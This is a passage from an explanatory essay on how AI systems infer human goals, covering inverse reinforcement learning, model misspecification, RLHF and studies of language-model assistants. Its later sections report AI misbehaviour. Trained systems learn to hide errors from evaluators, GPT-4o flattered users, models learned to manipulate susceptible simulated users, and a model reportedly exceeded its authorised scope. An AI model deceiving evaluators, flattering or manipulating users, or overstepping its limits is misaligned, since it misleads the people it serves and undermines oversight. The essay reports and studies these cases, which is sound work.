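Watching Alice play another hand might help show what she wants, but an observer would have to assume that she understands the game and acts on what she knows. Under those assumptions, if she knew Bob's cards and called when she was sure to lose, she would seem to want him to win. Examining her brain raises a similar problem, because the observer would have to know which activity represents Bob's cards.

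### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the problem by splitting a person into two parts. The reward function contains what the person wants. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The learner sees only the result:

behaviour = planner(reward function)

For any reward function, some planner turns it into the behaviour the learner saw, so a learner that assumes nothing about the planner can't rule out any reward function. Anything it does to help will be at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made, under some reward function that fits the evidence.

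When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this preference favours absurd explanations. Take the man who always uses the stairs:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does whatever is best right now | 1 for taking the stairs, 0 for anything else |
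| Does whatever is worst right now | −1 for taking the stairs, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the stairs whatever he wants | 0 for everything |

Each row fits his behaviour perfectly and needs a program only slightly longer than one that just describes what he does. A believable account would be longer, because it might have to include how much he values exercise and how much he overestimates the wait for the lift.

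The believable account also has an opposite that explains the behaviour equally well. In it, the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever reward function it receives. These changes cancel out, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is only slightly longer. We therefore can't distinguish the man's goals from their opposites by preferring short programs. Considering the programs' running time doesn't solve the problem either.

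More data won't remove this ambiguity. Larian and colleagues' teaching algorithm uses several environments because a reward function that fits one may fail in another. But the reversed account predicts the same behaviour as the original in every environment.

Part of the argument is less formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also can't prove that believable accounts are long, so they offer evidence. For instance, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include many such details.

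### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People often agree when they judge someone's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that observation alone can't supply. One might be that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

Researchers try to get around this problem by building in assumptions about how people plan. The Boltzmann model, for example, assumes that people choose better options more often, which rules out the reversed planner. Other methods infer a particular bias, such as short-sighted planning, along with the goal. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to have a neural network learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that they concluded this is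 difficult without prior knowledge. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) says the method gave very little benefit, which Shah and colleagues blamed on the network's imprecise planning.

Those who reply this way accept Armstrong and Mindermann's argument and try to choose good assumptions. Choosing them is hard because people disagree about what counts as rational. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people gave different answers to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

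A machine's assumptions about people also affect how far it should defer to them. If it infers that someone has good goals but plans badly, it can get a higher score by taking decisions away from them. If it assumes that people always choose well, it may show them manipulative advertisements and infer from their purchases that they really like the product.

### When irrational people are easier to read

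Chan and colleagues found that if the learner knows what kind of mistakes a person makes, those mistakes can make the person's goal easier to infer. In one of their simulations, a driver has to merge between two other cars. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges and stays in lane, however much she cares about speed. A short-sighted driver does the same if she cares only a little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she goes off the road to overtake the car in front. The learner can therefore tell from the short-sighted driver's behaviour whether she cares a little or a lot about speed, which it can't tell from the other driver's.

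The simulated drivers had four possible reward functions. When they planned seven steps ahead, they behaved much the same under all four, and the learner gave the right one a probability of 25%, no better than a blind guess. When they planned only three steps ahead, it gave the right one 50%. (These are geometric averages, converted from the researchers' log losses.)

Random mistakes can also help the learner. A robot's owner who never makes mistakes always points to the better place for a mug, whether slightly or far better. An owner who follows the Boltzmann model points to it more often when the difference is bigger, so a learner that knows β and sees enough choices can infer how strong her preference is.

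Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments. For seven of the eight, including optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, the learner could infer more about the person's goal when the person had some degree of the bias than when the person was perfectly rational. However, this comparison used the most informative degree of each bias, and many other degrees made the goal harder to infer. The learner also knew exactly which bias the person had and how strong it was.

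A learner's wrong assumption about how a person errs can do more harm than the error itself. Suppose a woman buys lunch at a stall on the corner and never considers a restaurant ten minutes away, because she doesn't plan further than the end of the street. Before seeing her choice, the learner thinks it equally likely that the restaurant is worth 4 to her and the stall 1, or the other way round. If it assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1, her choice makes it 95% sure that she prefers the stall. If it knows how far ahead she plans, it stays at 50%, because she would have gone to the stall either way.

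If she really prefers the restaurant, the learner that assumed Boltzmann choice would have done better to ignore her lunch choice. Chan and colleagues similarly found in simulations that when the person had a systematic bias, a learner that assumed Boltzmann choice could do worse than one that kept its prior beliefs. Whether the learner used the right model of the person made much more difference than which bias the person had.

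The learner didn't need a perfect model of the person to do better than it did by assuming Boltzmann choice. In many cases it did much better if it knew the type of bias, even with the wrong strength. It could still do better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, ignoring everything after a few steps and discounting the future too heavily.

All of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues point out that testing real people would require knowing what they want, which researchers could find out only by making assumptions about their irrationality. Chan and colleagues also suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when giving demonstrations. This might make the demonstrations more informative, but a learner that didn't know about the training could misinterpret them badly.

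### A tiny bias in the worst possible place

Hong and colleagues asked what happens when the model is almost right. They measured its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones. For example, if someone always picks the same option out of five and the model gives each option equal probability, the divergence is 1.6.

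They give an example in which a tiny error in the model leads to the opposite conclusion. Think of it as a dimmer switch that people can set anywhere from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A number θ between 0 and 1 describes a person's taste, and the reward for setting *a* is

*a*^θ × (1 − *a*)^(1 − θ)

Someone with θ near 0 likes the room dark, and someone with θ near 1 likes it bright. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice sees a person choose the brightest setting and infers that θ is near 1.

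Now suppose that people who like the dark greatly overrate a sliver of settings at the bright end, and are about a billion times more likely to choose each one than the model predicts. If the sliver is a trillionth of the dial wide, they still choose a setting in it less than once in a thousand times, and the divergence is only about 0.01. But someone who chooses a setting in the sliver almost certainly likes the dark, so the learner concludes the opposite of the truth.

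Hong and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small divergence between the assumed model and the person's actual behavior can make the squared error in θ more than half the largest possible. This holds for any sequential decision problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations.

They think this is unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions the learner happens to see. Each of those actions is the most likely single point on the dial, but the peak around it is so narrow that people rarely choose a point within it.

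### When errors stay in proportion

Hong and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result. Under certain conditions,

average squared error in θ ≤ (2 ÷ *c*) × average divergence

This limits the error in the inferred reward function to a fixed multiple of the error in the model. The number *c* measures how sharply the data favour one value of θ over others. If the divergence is 0.02, the limit is 0.04 when *c* is 1, and 0.4 when *c* is 0.1. When people with different goals behave alike, *c* is small and the guarantee is weak.

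The main condition is strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as θ rises, it can't become more likely again as θ rises further. The dimmer example breaks it because the brightest settings are very likely when θ is almost 0, unlikely just above that, and likely again near 1. Ordinary behaviour can break it too. In a small grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

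Even when the condition holds, the guarantee can be too loose to use. For a person who discounts the future differently from what the learner assumes, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × difference in γ ÷ ((1 − learner's γ) × (1 − person's γ))

With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the limit is 500, which allows practically any behaviour.

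The errors in their simulations did much less harm to inference. In three gridworlds, simulated people could cross dangerous ground to reach a goal or settle for a smaller prize nearby. Some were short-sighted, and others underestimated how often they would slip. In another test, the learner watched a simulated player land a spacecraft and inferred where the landing pad was. Some players misjudged the engines' power, and others were still learning the game. In all these tests, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward function.

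Ten real people also played the landing game. They often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these players, then gradually changed the learner's model of the player from near-optimal play to this imitation. As the model got closer to the imitation, the learner inferred the pad's position more accurately.

This test was easier than improving a model of real people. The player whose goal the learner had to infer was the imitation itself, so each change moved the model directly towards the correct one. Researchers who study real people don't know which changes will do that. The learner also had only one number to infer.

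The linear limit is compatible with Milli and Dragan's tea and coffee example, in which the model that predicted behaviour better was worse for inferring the goal. A smaller divergence lowers the maximum error, but the actual error can still rise within that limit.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors in the model of the person do no harm when the learner has unlimited data. An error passes their weaker test if the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one, and their stricter test if it ranks all policies in the same order.

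The comparison covered three models of the person: optimal choice, Boltzmann choice, and maximum causal entropy, in which the person seeks reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping each choice unpredictable.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None, and even a correct model doesn't guarantee the ranking |
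| Boltzmann choice | Any, as long as the best actions are the likeliest and every action is possible | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong α |

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same result for the ranking under maximum causal entropy.

A wrong β is harmless here because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. If the learner assumes that β is 2 when it is really 1, it infers rewards half as large as the true ones, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β was harmful, but their learner had only five signals, so it could treat a few of the person's mistakes as strong evidence. With unlimited data, those mistakes average out.

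Inference fails under all three models if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or is wrong about where actions lead, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a family of such functions, which differ by an arbitrary number for each state. Suppose the learner assumes that γ is 0.9 and gives the kitchen the number 1,000. Entering the kitchen then earns an extra 900 points, and leaving at the next step loses 1,000, which is worth 900 after discounting. These cancel out, so the learner has no reason to reject this reward function.

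If the person's γ is really 0.89, the loss on leaving is worth only 890, so every trip through the kitchen gains 10 points. If the kitchen's number is a million, each trip gains 10,000. Even when the two discount factors differ only slightly, a large enough number can make this gain outweigh everything the person actually cares about.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1. It shows that any error in the discount factor or about where actions lead, however small, can put the inferred reward function at a distance of 0.5 from the true one. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking. Errors in the discount factor matter in practice because studies of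 how people discount future rewards give a wide range of estimates.

Skalse and Abate also prove that people with opposite goals can behave almost identically. Suppose tea is worth 0.01 more than coffee to one woman and 0.01 less to another. At β = 1, the first chooses tea 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so an AI with a slightly wrong model could mistake one for the other. The mistake would hardly matter to people who care so little. But someone with a strong preference who chooses very carelessly would show the same percentages, and it would matter to her.

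These results seem much worse than Hong and colleagues' linear limit, but Skalse and Abate criticise how that limit measures error. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot without changing any decision. Two reward functions with very small values can be close together and still rank every policy in opposite orders. The limit also requires a single reward function to fit the data best, which is rarely true. Hong and colleagues acknowledge these limitations.

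The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about which reward functions are possible. Most of Skalse and Abate's results allow any reward function, including one with a million-point adjustment for the kitchen. Hong and colleagues' learner inferred one number in a fixed formula, and Chan and colleagues' learners considered at most 64 reward functions in the random environments. Such limits can exclude the worst cases. Skalse and Abate note, for example, that a wrong discount factor can be harmless if only one particular step ever earns a reward. But a designer who allows too few reward functions may exclude the one that matches what the person wants.

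### Evaluators who see only part of the work

A model can correctly describe how someone chooses and still be wrong about what they believe. This is a problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare examples of an AI system's work and developers train the system to produce work people would prefer. The usual method assumes that evaluators see everything the system did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed what happens when evaluators see only part of it.

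They assume that the evaluator forms a belief about what happened and follows the Boltzmann model using that belief:

P(prefers *A* to *B*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (expected value of *A* − expected value of *B*)))

Each expected value is an average over everything that could have produced what the evaluator saw, with each possibility weighted by how likely she thinks it is. Her belief is what Jeon and colleagues call the grounding function.

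In their example, an assistant tries to install software and fails. It can leave the error message visible or hide it. If the evaluator sees no error, she doesn't know whether the assistant hid one or never touched the computer. Suppose that leaving the computer alone is worth 0 to her, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because it is harder to fix. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing, the clean log has an expected value of

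0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2

At β = 1, she will prefer the clean log to the visible error 98% of the time. A system trained on many such comparisons learns that a hidden failure is worth −1.2, the same as doing nothing, so it learns to hide its errors. She would prefer the visible error only if she thought there was less than a one-in-six chance that the assistant had done nothing.

Lang and colleagues call the gap between −1.2 and −6 an overestimation error. They call it deceptive inflation when training makes such errors larger on average than they would be under the truly best policy. A system can also sacrifice real value to correct an evaluator's low opinion of good work, which they call overjustification. For instance, it may clutter its output with detailed logs.

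If the same events always look the same to the evaluator, a policy that looks best to her but isn't truly best provably shows at least one of these faults. A system can show them without intending to deceive anyone. More careful choices by the evaluator, modeled as a higher β, wouldn't help, because she would only follow her mistaken belief more reliably.

The problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about the results, because she could then allow for errors she can't see. Lang and colleagues say this is unrealistic, so they consider a learner that is given what the evaluator would believe after seeing each log and takes this into account. In small experiments, this could improve the system's performance. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) applies the same idea to scalable oversight, the problem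 of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check.

Even a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs may not be able to infer what she wants. Suppose clean logs always leave her 80% sure that the assistant did nothing and 20% sure that it hid a failure. If her feedback averages these outcomes to −1.2, doing nothing could be worth 0 and a hidden failure −6, or doing nothing could be worth −1.5 and a hidden failure 0. Under the second pair of values, a system would choose to break the installation and hide the error over leaving the computer alone. If she also rated some cases in which she could see that the assistant had done nothing, the learner could find the value of doing nothing and then calculate the value of a hidden failure.

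## Do language-model assistants read their users this way?

The people who help train chatbots do much the same job as the evaluator who compared installation logs. They usually see one prompt with two answers and pick the better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives some reasons for asking people to compare instead of demonstrate: comparing is much easier, the evaluator needn't be good at the task, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

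### Two answers and one formula

With two answers, A and B, the choice set has two options and the Boltzmann choice model shrinks to

P(she picks A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

The scores come from a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and produces a number. Developers adjust the network to make the evaluators' actual choices as probable as possible. When the network scores answer A above answer B but an evaluator picked B, training narrows the gap. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

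Most of the inference happens before the user arrives. The reward model learns what evaluators tended to prefer, and the chatbot applies the result to everyone. Suppose three in four evaluators prefer A to B. At β = 1, the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is ln 3, or about 1.1. The gap is the same whether every evaluator slightly prefers A and sometimes chooses B by mistake, or a quarter of them firmly prefer B. In the second case, a user who shares the minority's preference will get answers suited to the majority.

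### Judging the outcome or the decision

The formula doesn't specify what the score measures. For behaviour that takes several steps, researchers usually assume that people add up the rewards they see in each clip and tend to prefer the clip with the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, think this assumption is wrong. They describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall when the clip ends. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second car loses any reward during its clip, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the first clip.

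Their alternative is that people judge how good the decisions were. It measures each clip by its regret, which is how much worse the driver did than the best available driving:

regret = value at the start − (reward during the clip + value at the end)

Some invented numbers show the difference.

| Clip | Value at the start | Reward during the clip | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
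| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The second driver could not have done better than the scrape, so the regret is 0. At β = 1, the usual model predicts that 99% of people will prefer the car that is about to crash. The regret model uses regret in the same formula, with less regret counting as better, and predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the escape.

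When luck is involved, the regret model judges a decision by its average result, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some prize, and refusing it is worth 0. People who judge outcomes will rank a win above refusing and refusing above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. If they never make mistakes, a learner can't tell from any number of their comparisons whether the gamble is worth taking. People who judge decisions will prefer the clips of gambling, win or lose, to the refusal if the prize is 11, and will prefer the refusal if it is 9.

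Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited online, who compared pairs of short clips of a delivery van on a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, depending on the road. The participants had learned these values and driven the van themselves. After the researchers removed people who seemed not to understand the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

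The regret model predicted people's choices better than the usual model did, but neither predicted them well. On average, the usual model gave the choice people made a probability of 54% and the regret model gave it 57%, compared with 50% for a coin flip. (These are geometric averages, converted from losses of 0.62 and 0.57.) The more convincing evidence for the regret model is that people still leaned towards the van that had improved its position when the difference in reward between two clips stayed the same.

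The regret model also led to near-perfect driving more often than the other model when the learner had few comparisons, though both models did so when it had many. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision. That is reasonable for someone who has just practised driving the van, but much less so for someone comparing two answers about tax law.

### Why the difference mostly disappears in a chatbot

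When an evaluator compares single answers, the reward model fits one number per answer. The way she judges changes only what that number means. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that training on such single steps effectively removes the difference between the preference models.

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with an equation, and it can give either the answer or a hint that would help her solve the next ten by herself. If an evaluator judges only the immediate outcome, the score leaves out those ten equations, but a score for the decision already includes them. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of each reply separately, as though nothing came after it. This is hard to justify if the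 scores measure immediate outcomes, because conversations go on. If they measure decisions, the training method is correct, though the developers' explanation for it is wrong, because each score already accounts for what comes later.

The distinction matters again when scores are added up over a long conversation. On the decision view, the best possible reply always scores 0, so a chatbot with error-free scores would gain nothing by prolonging the conversation. But learned scores contain errors. If a series of steps leads back to its starting point and scores more than 0 in total, the chatbot does best by repeating it forever, like the dog that kept circling for praise. If every such loop scores less than 0, the chatbot will try to finish as soon as possible, even when it should continue.

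Knox and colleagues tested this in small simulated grids. Adding up the scores changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop correctly predicted whether adding them up would help or hurt. They therefore think the usual assumption does surprisingly little harm on average, but warn against trusting it blindly.

Researchers can also try to make people fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of doing this: showing people the quantities in the model, training them to follow a particular model, and rewording the question. The first was only a proof of concept, because a designer who knew those quantities wouldn't need to ask. Rewording the question moved people towards the chosen model, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

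### What language models expect of people

A chatbot also picks up expectations about people from text, apart from anything it learns from comparisons. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested five models from 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 9,831 choices between gambles, each answered by at least 15 people. A typical question might offer a sure $50 or a 60% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $60 on average, but many people would take the $50.

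When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would choose, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of picking the option with the higher average payoff. People's real choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.61 with the real choices, and the best of the five models reached 0.64. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but no more accurate, and GPT-4-Turbo seemed at times to ignore the probabilities. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to people's real choices than its predictions about people had been.

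Liu and colleagues then asked the models to infer what a person wanted from their choice. They reused a psychology experiment in which people ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each one suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Taking that sweet over two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else was on offer. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking and 0.95 with a calculation that applies Bayes' rule to the Boltzmann choice model, as a literal learner would. With electric shocks in place of sweets, the correlation with people was 0.87 and the best of the calculations reached only 0.74, so GPT-4o departed from the formula in some of the same ways people do.

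People also expect others to be more rational than they are. These models therefore interpreted choices much as a human onlooker would, which may be why they seem to understand us even though they predict our choices poorly. The study didn't include human predictions for the same gambles, so it can't show whether people would have predicted any better. Choices about gambles and sweets are also very different from a request for help with a letter.

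All five models are now old. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of language models for human biases and found that, in tasks about preferences, the more advanced or larger models answered more like people. In tasks about beliefs, the advanced large models often answered rationally. But the experiments show how the models themselves choose, which may differ from how they expect users to choose. It is therefore unclear whether Liu and colleagues' result still holds for current assistants.

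### Hearing what the user left out

The guest who suspected some of the biscuits were stale compared what the speaker said with what else she could have said. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to make this comparison explicitly and tested whether doing so helped the models understand what speakers imply.

Their main model was Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and it produced its own training material. In one run it wrote 6,000 short situations with questions about what somebody meant, then rated their quality and discarded half. It answered the rest using a script for considering what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. The researchers kept the answers that the model judged correct and trained it on them without the script, so that it would learn to make the comparison unprompted. Finally, they used reinforcement learning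 to reward correct interpretations.

They also trained a version through the same stages with a general instruction to think about the speaker's meaning, but none to consider alternatives. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests. PragMega covers many kinds of implied meaning, Ludwig tests whether a model can tell if an indirect reply means yes or no, and MetoQA covers expressions such as "the White House denied it", where a building stands for the people in it.

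| Test | Before training | General instruction | Comparing alternatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega | 81.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Ludwig | 82.7 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| MetoQA | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

The full method raised scores by 5.5 points on average, and the general instruction alone raised them by 3. The standard errors on these scores are about 1.4 to 3 points, so the extra benefit of comparing alternatives is uncertain on any one test. A smaller Qwen model also did best with the full method on nearly every test, which makes the extra benefit more believable.

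Park and colleagues also sorted the model's wrong answers on PragMega by type of error. The model missed the speaker's intention 22 times, down from 40, and took the words too literally 15 times, down from 30. But it drew unsupported conclusions about as often as before. A pragmatic learner is prone to that error. If someone says that some of the biscuits are fresh, the learner may conclude that the rest are not, when the speaker may not have tried them.

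The tests are in English, and each question has one accepted answer, which assumes an ordinary speaker in an ordinary situation. A model that scores close to humans usually chooses the interpretation most people would, but its score is weak evidence of how well it would understand a particular user with unusual habits.

In a conversation, the model also has to choose its words with the listener in mind. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned Frank and Goodman's experiment into a game for pairs of language models. Both see a list of objects, and the speaker names one feature of the target at a time until the listener identifies the object. A listener who considers what the speaker could have named instead will often need fewer turns. Pairs get full marks for finishing in as few turns as two ideal players, and almost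 nothing if they generally have to go through every relevant feature, as a literal listener would.

OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, did much better than DeepSeek V3.2, but neither scored particularly high. Wang and colleagues then trained two smaller models with an algorithm that accounts for how each player's learning will affect the other's. This raised the scores, slightly more when the trained model was the listener. But the researchers used a Bayesian calculation to generate the dialogues for the first stage of training, so the models were learning to play with partners who behave as the theory predicts, which users may not do.

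### Follow-ups and thumbs

People using an assistant keep giving it signals without being asked to compare responses. They rephrase a question, complain, say thanks or press a thumbs-up button. These signals are ambiguous. "Make it shorter" may mean that the assistant misjudged what the user wanted, or that she has since decided to send the text to her boss.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), Yuhan Liu, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi looked for such feedback in two large collections of real conversations. They tested whether a model learned more from the content of a user's follow-up than from only whether the user seemed pleased. Using the content helped on a test of short questions written by researchers, but not on a test of longer, more complex requests. A model can learn from a complaint that something went wrong, but in a complicated task that may not be enough to work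 out what a good answer would have been.

Rating buttons give a user a smaller choice set than a sentence does, since she can only press thumbs-up, press thumbs-down or do nothing. A learner that ignores the third option will learn mostly from users who tend to give ratings. Users also rate what they can see at that moment. If a chatbot tells a user that her business plan is brilliant, she may press thumbs-up months before she finds out whether the plan is good.

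### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 such ratings contributed to a failure in ChatGPT, which OpenAI described in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. On 25 April the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered people. OpenAI says the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

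OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also included changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

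A made-up example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the ratings score it 2 points below. If the ratings make up a quarter of the total, the candid reply still scores a quarter of a point higher overall. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores half a point higher, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

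OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery. It went with the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial had much the same weakness as the thumbs ratings, because people who enjoy being agreed with will also enjoy a model that agrees with them.

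By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the updated model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day. In its first post, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The posts are OpenAI's own account, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish an experiment that removed only the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

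### When the assistant changes the feedback

The models of inference in the earlier sections treat a signal as evidence of what a person already wants. A chatbot talks to the person before she rates it, so it can also affect the rating. Kaufmann and colleagues raise the concern that a system learning from human feedback may have an incentive to manipulate its teacher into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy, or may learn to exploit errors in people's judgement.

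Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested the concern in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to earn good ratings from simulated users in several everyday uses of a chatbot. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this improved ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.

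A very small gain in reward is enough to push training in this direction. Suppose all users approve of 70% of honest replies, and the 2% of users who are susceptible approve of 95% of manipulative ones. A model that manipulates only the susceptible users raises its average approval from 70% to 70.5%. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the change, and a tester who isn't susceptible would see only honest replies.

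Adding safety training, or having another language model filter out bad replies during training, helped in some of Williams and colleagues' tests but backfired in others, sometimes leading to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn to manipulate users from ratings alone, without anyone intending it. It doesn't show how often this happens with real people, because the users were all simulated and the researchers chose what would sway them.

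### Misreading a request and disregarding it

An assistant that does the wrong thing may have misunderstood what the person wanted, or it may have understood but done something else because its training rewarded that. Both can produce the same behavior. If you ask a chatbot for an honest opinion of your poem and get only praise, it may have inferred that you wanted encouragement, or it may have represented your request correctly and produced the kind of response that usually gets a thumbs-up.

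A better model of the person helps with the misreading but not with the other problem. It could make that problem worse, since Williams and colleagues' models had to tell users apart to target the susceptible ones. The same models behaved properly with other users, so the result is hard to explain as a simple misreading. The GPT-4o case is less clear. OpenAI's explanation concerns how it weighted its reward signals, and a model trained on those signals could have flattered people whether or not it had an accurate idea of what they wanted.

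Restating the request more plainly can help show whether the assistant misunderstood it. If the behaviour then stops, misunderstanding is the more likely explanation. If the assistant can correctly describe the limit it was given and still crosses it, misunderstanding is less likely, although a model can describe a rule when asked and fail to apply it in the middle of a long task. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That finding alone doesn't show whether the model misread its limits or understood and disregarded them.

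## How can a learner notice and limit its own misreadings?

A user can restate her request only after she notices a misreading, and by then the assistant may have deleted the wrong file. A learner could prevent some of this damage by noticing when its model of her fits her behavior badly, by asking before it acts, or by letting her stop it. Designers can also change what people see and do so that their signals fit the learner's model better.

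### When no explanation fits

Suppose a robot watches a woman put away ten mugs. She puts six blue ones on the shelf and four white ones in the cupboard. The robot considers only two reward functions, and neither takes colour into account. In one, the shelf is better by 1, and in the other, the cupboard is better by 1. If the robot assumes that β is 3, it will be 99.8% sure that she prefers the shelf, and will put the next white mug there.

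But someone who preferred the shelf and chose that reliably would put four or more of ten mugs in the cupboard less than once in a thousand times. The robot can notice this if it treats β as unknown too:

belief in *r* and β after the signal ∝ P(signal if *r* and β are right) × prior belief in *r* and β

Suppose the robot initially believes that β is equally likely to be 0 or 3. After the ten mugs, it will be 99.8% sure that β is 0, but its belief that she prefers the shelf will still be about 50%. The robot learns that its explanations are poor but nothing about what she wants, because at β = 0 every reward function gives the signal the same probability.

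In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to a robot arm, extending their 2018 method. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and value, so they kept the overall size of the rewards fixed to ensure that a low β meant the same thing for every hypothesis.

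In their first test, 12 people guided the arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three aims: moving efficiently, staying near the table and staying away from the laptop. The researchers told people to protect the laptop, and the robot inferred the right aim, with a high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. The other two came too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all 12, its best estimate of β fell from about 100 to about 1, but it still found the right aim.

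The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, an aim the robot could not represent. The robot ended up assigning roughly equal probability to every aim it could represent, and its estimate of β was near the bottom of the range.

The method sometimes failed when the person started from a different position. Some of the routes that avoided the person's body now also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently concluded that the aim was to avoid the laptop. The method also worked less well when people were trying to keep the cup near the table. It scored a demonstration highest if the cup was lowered immediately, but most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked careless. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the aim clearly.

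### Deciding how much to learn from a push

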